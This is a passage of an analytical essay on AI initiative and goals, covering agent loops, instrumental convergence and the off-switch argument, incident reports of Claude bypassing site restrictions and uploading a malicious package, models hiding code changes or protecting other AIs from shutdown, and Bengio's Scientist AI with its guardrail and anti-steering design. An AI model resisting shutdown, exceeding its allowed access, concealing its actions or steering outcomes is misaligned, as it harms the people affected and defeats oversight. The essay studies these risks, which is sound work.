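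Goals may still stay narrow. Gradient descent adjusts the whole network to perform better on the training task, and machinery for caring about anything else does not improve performance, so training may find a task-specific goal more easily. But a system with wider goals could perform the task equally well as a means to those goals, so good performance does not show which kind of system training has produced. Which kind is simpler for a network to represent probably varies from task to task.

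Whether a model benefits from acting in the world also depends on its task. A model that predicts a fixed text cannot improve its predictions by changing the world, but a model rewarded for improving its understanding of the world could get more reward by running experiments, which are actions in the world.

The closest real case to the imagined player is the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in July 2026 and took information from Hugging Face. Its goal may have been only to do well on the test, and it may have had no interest in Hugging Face itself. But the test ran on a computer that turned out to have a route to other computers, and the model found that route useful. A system can therefore act in the world without having any goal *about* the world, if its task gives it a reason to.

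### Waiting for a request

Defenders of indifference most often rely on the second condition. Boudry writes that language models will "just sit there impassively until the end of time" if nobody asks them anything, and he quotes Kaplan making the same point about superintelligent systems. Drexler's notion of responsive agency is a more developed version of this argument. In *The Resource Frame*, he expects it to remain workable at every level of capability, including for "civilizational megaprojects".

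This is correct for a language model on its own, which does nothing until a program runs it. But that program can be a short loop. It gives the model a task and a list of available tools, and the model writes a command. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This continues until the model writes that it has finished or the program reaches a preset limit. The loop prompts the model at every step, so the model never acts unprompted. A daily timer or an incoming email can start the loop, and one of the available tools may be a command that starts further loops.

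Laplane's patients, who could do a task when asked and then became inactive again, had no such loop. With a companion who kept asking what came next, they might have done a fair amount of work. Initiative in this sense is a property of the model and program together, and adding it takes very little engineering. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to add it, since an assistant that needs a request for every step saves its user less time.

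How much a model can do from a single request depends on how far it gets before it fails. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this by a "time horizon", which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. One reader of Boudry's essay objected that AI agents already pursue goals for about an hour, and that the horizon doubles roughly every seven months. METR's original chart already showed a faster doubling, every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original set, as well as tasks that were more open-ended (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). All these lengths are in human working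 time, so a model may take much less time, or more.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take a human about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

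Checkable software tasks may also overstate the models' abilities. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam (2026) makes the sharpest criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares benchmark-based estimates with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. He calculates that, for tasks a model completes 80% of the time, the estimates implied a horizon of 26.7 hours at the start of September. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which must have been about 12 minutes.

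If Naam is right, forecasts that rely on the longer horizons are doubtful. The point about initiative is much less affected, because horizons measure success, and an agent that fails at a long task may still have spent hours sending messages and changing files. Twelve minutes of skilled work is also enough for an agent to do something the computer's owner would regret.

### Who decides, and what persists

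Drexler proposes organising AI systems so that large projects still pass through human decisions, as they do in a well-run company, rather than relying on the systems to remain idle. Some models would draft alternative plans, others would help people compare them, and people would choose one or ask for changes. Other systems would then carry out limited tasks, and others would report on the results. Each system's authority and resources would be limited, but its intelligence would not need to be. A plan would be a proposal for people to accept or reject, and the model that wrote it would not be committed to carrying it out.

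This is a sensible way to let people keep the initiative, and Drexler claims only that it reduces risk. It depends on people continuing to make the choices. Whoever writes the loop can make it stop for approval after each plan or let it keep running, which is faster.

He and Boudry also stress that an AI "system" is often dozens of models, started when needed and then discarded. Boudry cites Séb Krier of Google, who criticises forecasters for assuming that AI capabilities must come in the form of a single entity with its own drives. No model in such a system lasts long enough to have a standing desire, but a goal might outlast the models that pursue it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, anticipated this when he suggested that populations of advanced software agents might resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of distinct persons. Since software can copy itself and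 switch bodies, he thought it might sometimes make more sense to distinguish such processes by their final goals than by their bodies or memories. Today, an ordinary project file can keep a goal going for months across short-lived models, if each new model reads what its predecessors were trying to achieve and continues their work.

Initiative can also appear partway through a task. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for cases in which a model pursues some motivation of its own against its user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. Its case studies include an agent that altered records and one that hid a change to some code. Kaplan could say that each agent had waited for input, since somebody had set it to work, but each then did something nobody had told it to do.

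### Fetching the coffee

An agent may do some things without being instructed to because they help it carry out the instructions it has. Philosophers distinguish final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. Bostrom's example of an instrumental goal is filing a tax return. Most people file one to stay out of trouble, not because they have a drive to do it.

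An agent could try to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. If its final goal extends some way into the future, it can usually do more for that goal by being around to work on it. Bostrom generalises this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals are useful for such a wide range of final goals and situations that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Burda and colleagues' curiosity-driven game-playing agents, which learned to avoid dying, are a small experimental example.

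Russell's coffee-fetching machine made the same point in the 2019 debate with LeCun and Zador. A little algebra shows what they disagreed about. Let V be the value of delivering the coffee, p the chance that a person will switch the machine off first, r the chance that disabling the person will itself stop the delivery, and k a penalty that the designers have attached to disabling people. Then:

advantage of pressing the button = V × (p − r) − k

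The machine presses the button when this is above zero. The numbers below are invented.

| Case | V | p | r | k | Advantage of pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's machine | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Zador's objection: people retaliate | 1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.19 |
| LeCun's objection: designers add a safeguard | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.49 |
| The same safeguard with a more valuable goal | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.5 | +9.5 |

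Russell was right that in his set-up the machine will press the button however small p is, even if it has no emotions or survival instinct. Zador replied that attacking people is risky and so seldom the best plan. He added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable forcefield around its off switch. This did not reassure Russell, because a machine that nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to avoid.

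LeCun's main answer was that designers would have to be extraordinarily stupid to leave out k, like building a car without brakes. The last row of the table shows that a safeguard can fail even when designers include it, if the penalty is too small for the stakes. Russell worried that designers omit things. His example was Facebook, which LeCun had said no longer chose content to maximise clicks. Russell took this as an admission that a very powerful system had been running on the wrong objective, while LeCun took it as evidence that people notice and correct bad objectives. LeCun expected correction to be easier with machines than with children or companies, because engineers can modify a machine's objective directly.

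Bostrom's paper identifies a problem with relying on correction. An agent's present goals are more likely to be achieved if it still has them later, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent anyone from changing them. Bostrom allows exceptions, such as an agent that might change its own goals to make itself trustworthy to others. But in general, a capable agent with a lasting, wrong goal would most resist the correction LeCun had in mind, and would also need it most.

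LeCun also argues that self-preservation stops mattering once the coffee has arrived. This is true of that task and agrees with Bostrom's requirement that the goal extend into the future. After delivery, V is no longer at stake, so the first term of the formula disappears. But a machine whose task was to keep an office supplied with coffee would never finish, so V would stay at stake.

### When the condition holds

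Drexler accepts the logic of instrumental convergence but thinks many people forget that it applies only to systems that *act on* final goals. A system may be able to reason about goals without acting on any. A base model could write an excellent account of why the coffee machine should press the button, but nothing in the model's own situation would give it a reason to press one. Drexler also cites Bostrom to support the idea that a system can be highly intelligent without having goals of its own. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes a slightly different claim, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This leaves open how common it is for a system to have no final goal.

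The condition rules out any argument that goes straight from intelligence to self-preservation, but it doesn't seem to exempt systems that merely respond to requests. Russell's machine is such a system in most ways that matter. Somebody wants coffee, and until the machine has fetched it, getting the coffee works as a final goal. The formula doesn't depend on whether the machine chose the task or would ever have started it unasked.

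Short tasks are the main protection for a responsive system. A machine that needs two minutes to fetch a cup is unlikely to be switched off in that time, and it could not use money or influence that took weeks to acquire. As tasks become longer, p rises and slower preparations become worthwhile, so systems can meet Drexler's condition to different degrees. A chatbot answering one question hardly meets it, an agent with a day's work comes closer, and a series of agents working from the same project file for a year might meet it fully, if the agents really chose their actions for the sake of the project.

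Drexler's main worry doesn't depend on AI systems having final goals. He writes that social media algorithms that select for engagement have fed addiction and polarisation by doing exactly what people had selected them to do. Russell used the same industry as his example of a badly chosen objective. They disagree about how to describe these systems, but on both descriptions the algorithms had large effects on the world without needing a goal beyond their task.

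### Unintended actions on real websites

The means to act are the condition that people control most directly, because they decide which tools, accounts and connections a system gets. That control can fail, as it did at Anthropic in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude did things on live systems that it should not have done, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on data and on one of its own tools. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judges that the cases found so far had minimal impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

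Across those earlier incidents, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and that it was willing to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". In the most worrying case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software repository.

The first problem shows that a system whose goals stop at the edge of its task can still affect the real world. As far as its reasoning showed, Claude often treated what it was doing as part of an exercise. It did not need a goal about the real world, or even a correct belief that it was in contact with it, to affect it. The second problem looks very much like indifference. This made harm more likely, because an agent that cared only about the task lacked the reason to stop that any concern for the people on the other end of the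 connection would have given it.

The finding about biased reasoning partly supports a more innocent reading, that Claude would have behaved well if it had understood where it was. But a tendency to explain away evidence that one's actions have real victims is not quite the same as an honest mistake, and the two findings together suggest that pressure to finish the task may have affected how Claude interpreted the evidence.

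None of this counts against premise 1, because Claude, like nearly all commercial assistants, had reward training, which may well have produced the persistence that took it past obstacles. The incidents are relevant to how easily a system with a task comes to act outside that task. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This does not change the model's tendencies, and customers who use Claude to work on the web cannot do the same.

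A developer could put a model that had learned only from demonstrations, without reward, into the same kind of loop with the same connections. It would probably give up sooner, since copying generally doesn't produce more persistence than the demonstrations contain. Its response to a blocked page would depend largely on what the people in its training data did when they met one, and many people look for a way around it.

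## Training a predictor to be indifferent to outcomes

Short tasks, human approval and restricted internet access limit what a system can do with its goals. Scientist AI is an attempt to build a very capable system that has no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio founded the Montreal nonprofit LawZero to develop it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) first set out the idea at length, as an alternative to AI agents. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes the formal case by analysing the system's central component, the Predictor, which receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05.

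Bengio thinks that pretraining a language model without any reward training would not make it indifferent to outcomes, because a model that imitates people picks up their drives. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he gives the example of AI models that disobeyed instructions to protect other AIs from shutdown. He finds this hard to explain by reward, since protecting another AI does not obviously help the model, but people do protect others like themselves. The example is only suggestive, because nearly all commercial models have also had reward training.

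Bengio and his colleagues therefore add two requirements. The first, contextualization, is that developers rewrite the training data so that it always distinguishes "someone claimed x" from "x". The second, consequence invariance, is that the real effects of the Predictor's answers never influence which version of it training produces. Ordinary pretraining already comes close to meeting the second requirement. The main difference between the Predictor and a base model is what they learn to predict.

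### Keeping claims apart from facts

Contextualization turns direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems into factual statements. It turns all other training data into communication acts, which are records of who said something, where and when. If the claim that the Earth is flat appears on a website, the data becomes a record that the website published this claim, which is true even though the claim is false.

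The Predictor then learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same evidence. The reasoner starts with a prior, which gives some weight to every possible account of how the world works and more weight to simpler ones. It then shifts weight towards the accounts that best explain the records:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here P_0 is the prior, D_n is the dataset of n records, and P_n(y | x) is the resulting probability of statement y in context x.

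The Predictor must estimate whether a claim is true in order to explain why somebody made it. A component called the Explainer suggests other possible causes, such as the writer's beliefs. Suppose the members of a club are equally likely to repeat a claim whether it is true or false. A thousand repetitions from them would then leave the odds that the claim is true unchanged. A language model trained on the same thousand repetitions, however, would become more likely to repeat the claim.

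The same applies to wishes. From a story in which a robot says that it must not let anyone switch it off, a base model learns to write such lines for robots, while the Predictor learns that an author wrote this line for a robot and has to explain why. When someone later asks the Predictor whether a statement is true, the robot's wish is at most evidence about authors.

The network still represents human aims, because the Predictor has to model what people want in order to explain what they write, just as Andreas's network had to infer the beliefs of its encyclopedia authors. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good Predictor would keep everything a language model knows, since one could ask it how likely each possible next word is. Anyone who asked this repeatedly could generate text one word at a time, which would bring back the simulated characters. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026),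 in *The Scientist AI*, hope that limiting the public to factual questions, with none about what an agent such as an expert chemist would do, will be enough to prevent this.

More fundamentally, the Predictor may not understand factual questions about people at all. Its verified facts come mostly from mathematics, code and science, while its records about psychology or politics are almost all communication acts. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will extend the distinction between facts and claims to these subjects, because a single fact about the world can explain many separate claims. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, could imagine this working well or "completely falling apart". Bengio replied that if it failed, the Predictor would be unsure and give probabilities far from 0 and 1.

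That would be a safe way to fail, but a less safe one is possible. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) was asked which part of the programme might prove hardest. He named the possibility that the meaning of the Predictor's hidden variables drifts during training. The Predictor could then confidently answer a slightly different question from the one it was asked. He has arguments that this should not happen, but said he could not completely rule it out.

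### A forecast that makes itself true

Consequence-invariance matters most when a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Bengio's example is an election in which people trust an AI system so much that they vote for whichever candidate it says will win. Suppose, using invented numbers, candidate A wins 99% of the time if the system publishes a chance above 50% for A, and 10% of the time otherwise.

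| Published chance that A wins | Real chance after publication | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 0.06 |
| 60% | 99% | 0.51 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.33 |

Forecasts of 99% and 10% would both come true. But if developers published forecasts from several versions of a predictor, waited for the results and kept the version with the lowest loss, they would tend to keep one that forecast a win for A, because that result is easier to predict. Over many elections, this would favour predictors that push voters towards predictable results. The developers would have used an ordinary prediction loss, with no reward for a political preference, but because the forecasts affected the results, the loss would reward influencing voters.

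A predictor that aimed at long-run accuracy would have stronger reasons to interfere. Bengio suggests in the interview that it might lie to gain more computing power, or might get people to kill each other because the world would then be easier to predict. This is the usual argument about instrumental goals, with accuracy as the final goal.

Training on a fixed dataset does not reward a network for influencing the outcomes it forecasts. The records end before anyone publishes the forecast, so a network that would later output 99% and one that would output 10% can have exactly the same loss, and gradient descent then favors neither. Developers must also choose between saved versions of the network without looking at how their forecasts turned out. They may add the election result to a later dataset, but only as one more record that a later version is trained to explain. Bengio also rules out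 *anticipated* feedback, in which training would use the network's own model of the world to estimate how a slanted forecast might reduce its future errors.

The system still has to answer the question about the election. Instead of asking the Predictor who will win, the software around it, called the scaffold, asks how likely A would be to win if the system published a given forecast q. This question has one right answer for each q, so the Predictor has nothing to choose between. The scaffold then looks for forecasts that would still be right after publication:

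q = Q(A wins | the system publishes q)

Q is the Predictor's answer. In the example, 99% and 10% both satisfy the equation. The scaffold either chooses between them using a rule that people wrote and can inspect, such as preferring the forecast less likely to cause harm, or publishes nothing.

People can now see the choice between the two forecasts, but someone still has to make it. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that the system could choose without regard to consequences, for example by picking the forecast that commits least about the future. Here that would be 10%, which is closer to even odds than 99%, so B would probably win. The rule doesn't depend on who wins, but applying it would still decide the election. An alternative from the 2025 proposal is to forecast as if the AI did not exist or had no effect on the world. This avoids the choice, but the forecast may become wrong as soon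 as voters read it.

The Predictor must also correctly predict what would happen after each possible forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues call this "an open problem", and past records presumably contain few examples to learn from. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data.

They also formally define consequence-invariance. Training is consequence-invariant if it updates the network in the same way when the possible futures are relabelled, provided the relabelling leaves the past alone and swaps only futures that the prior treats as equally likely. If A and B started out interchangeable, a rule that rewarded victories for A would fail this test, because swapping the names would change which predictors it rewarded.

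To illustrate the definition, they describe a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor publishes a chance between 25% and 75% that the next step will be to the right, that becomes the real chance, so every forecast in that range is accurate. A predictor could steer the counter to +10 by forecasting 75% whenever it was below +10 and 25% whenever it was above. But an invariant predictor has to treat left and right as mirror images. If it forecasts 75% at +5, it must forecast 25% at −5, which pushes the counter away from +10, so it cannot steer the counter to +10 from every starting point.

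It could still steer the counter to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues note this and say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has, which they do not analyse. They also require only the training to be invariant, since an imperfect network may make asymmetric errors.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Training that never favours steering might still accidentally produce a predictor that steers. To limit the damage, the designers add a guardrail against a specified harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the probability of that event compared with saying nothing. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they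 would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, using it would raise the odds of the harmful event by more than a set amount. To do so it would usually have to underestimate the risk again and again, in just the places where a harmful plan needs approval. The main theorem limits the chance that training produces such a predictor:

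probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Both terms depend on sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the fraction of dangerous predictors within a band. If at most one in a billion random predictors were dangerous in every band, and training made dangerous ones up to 1,000 times more common, the probability would be at most one in a million.

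The bound holds because the overall chance is an average over the bands, and in no band can the chance exceed C_bad × R_shell. The strength of the bound depends on how large these two numbers are, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because serious harm takes coordination. Suppose a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 of its messages to each of them. If 1% of the predictors in a band made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. In real networks, errors often share a cause. For example, a network that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could approve thousands of manipulative messages.

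Even if dangerous predictors were extremely rare, training could still find one unless C_bad were small. Bengio gave the example of Go in his talk. He estimated that if only one move in a hundred is good and a game takes about 100 moves, random play has a 10^−200 chance of finding a winning strategy. AlphaZero still became extremely strong because the results of its games guided its training. Bengio argues that C_bad is small because consequence-invariant training gets no such guidance toward dangerous predictors.

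That is a good argument about feedback, but a fixed dataset can contain the same information. Ruoss and colleagues' smaller chess network got no feedback from its own games, but training it to copy Stockfish made strong play far more likely than in a random network. So consequence-invariance alone cannot keep C_bad small. The training target must also be free of steering, so contextualization matters more to the safety argument than the formula suggests.

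| What the safety case assumes | Support so far |
|---|---|
| Dangerous predictors are rare in every band | An informal argument that harm takes many coordinated errors |
| Training does not make them much more common | An informal argument from consequence-invariance |
| The ideal posterior would itself be safe behind the guardrail | None in general; developers must check it for each use |
| Nobody has chosen the data or the prior in order to steer outcomes | None; deliberate attacks are outside the argument |

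The third assumption is needed because many answers that are acceptable individually could be harmful together. Harm is also judged using the posterior, so a hazard for which the data contain no evidence would not count as harmful.

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler argument for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor should come so close to the ideal posterior that it is just as safe. But this argument applies only in the limit, which no real network reaches.

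### Objections and replies

Training might produce a mesa-optimizer, a learned optimizer with its own goal. Bengio and colleagues reply that the bound applies whatever the source of the errors. A mesa-optimizer would still have to make a coordinated set of errors. Such sets are rare among predictors with the same loss, and training does not encourage them. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

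This reply is weaker than it looks, because a single optimizer could coordinate thousands of errors. It therefore matters how many networks contain such an optimizer, and the number of errors it makes is little evidence of that. The developers must include questions about harm in training, and errors on those questions raise the training loss, which gives some protection. But an optimizer that erred only on a few unusual questions would raise the loss very little.

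A network might also contain knowledge that it cannot or does not put into words. Researchers call the problem of extracting it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Scientist AI reduces the problem by making the Explainer state its reasons in ordinary language and the Predictor assign each reason a probability consistent with the others. Bengio and colleagues accept that beliefs which never become statements could remain hidden. In his talk, Bengio argued that safety needs only one-sided honesty, meaning that the system may fail to reveal some of its knowledge but people can trust it when it is highly confident. A guardrail can then treat uncertainty as a reason to refuse. His argument holds only as data and computing power grow without limit, and it would fail if the meanings of the hidden variables drifted.

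Training might favour dangerous predictors by coincidence if they share some feature that gradient descent responds to, such as the shape of the loss around them. Bengio and colleagues admit that consequence-invariance doesn't rule this out. They expect the effect to depend on the number of coordinated errors that a particular harm requires, which should be far smaller than the number of questions the Predictor can answer. Researchers could test this by training many networks to a similar loss and checking whether features such as their gradients predict which ones are dangerous. They could also search for dangerous predictors within a band. Finding many would show that R_shell is not small, but a search that found none would not be enough to show that R_shell is small.

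The surrounding software could also make an indifferent predictor the main component of an agent that pursues goals. A program could ask the Predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve some goal, then take the action with the highest probability, much as Ruoss and colleagues' larger chess network chose its moves. Wiblin raises this as an old criticism of such proposals, and Bengio answers that he wants to build agents like this. He would train the part that chooses actions together with the guardrail, so that this part does not learn to exploit questions the guardrail answers unreliably. The 2026 paper does not extend its safety argument to such agents.

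According to *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong critique of the 2025 proposal, even a written answer might be dangerous. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might list steps that include building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail is supposed to catch such answers, but it can do so only if the Predictor identifies them as dangerous.

According to the same critique, no one can learn what causes what from observations alone, because the same correlations fit several causal explanations. A system that cannot experiment would therefore fall behind those that can. A commenter replies that a few assumptions help a great deal, such as the assumption that causes come before their effects, which Bengio and colleagues build in. Their data can also include experiments by other people or agents. If the critique is nevertheless right, developers will be tempted to let the Predictor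 learn from its own experiments, which could bring back the feedback the design is meant to exclude. Bengio instead proposes that the Predictor estimate how informative a proposed experiment would be, and that the software around it choose the experiment and check its safety.

The critique's last objection is that a model trained on human text can always play a malicious character. Contextualization is meant to prevent this, and only experiments can show whether it does.

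### What LawZero has built so far

The 2026 paper contains theorems and arguments but no trained Predictor. It lists what contextualization must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and it leaves open how to approximate the posterior efficiently. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions rather than an absolute guarantee. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that building was under way and that they were testing each component at increasing scales.

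In the interview, given before the paper came out, Bengio described two kinds of experiment. In one, LawZero would train models of under about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare their honesty and ability with those of ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune an existing model, preferably one trained without reinforcement learning, on contextualized data. Fine-tuning is much cheaper and would produce a more capable system, but the mathematical argument would no longer apply, because it requires training from scratch. A fine-tuned model might also keep whatever it had already learned from imitating people.

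In LawZero's early experiments, most of the open models it tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. Bengio suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. The drop in scores makes it hard to tell whether training for honesty reduces a model's ability or only removes an advantage it had on the tests.

LawZero's first product will probably be more modest than a complete Scientist AI. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, its immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models. The indifferent predictor would then check the actions of agents trained with reward.
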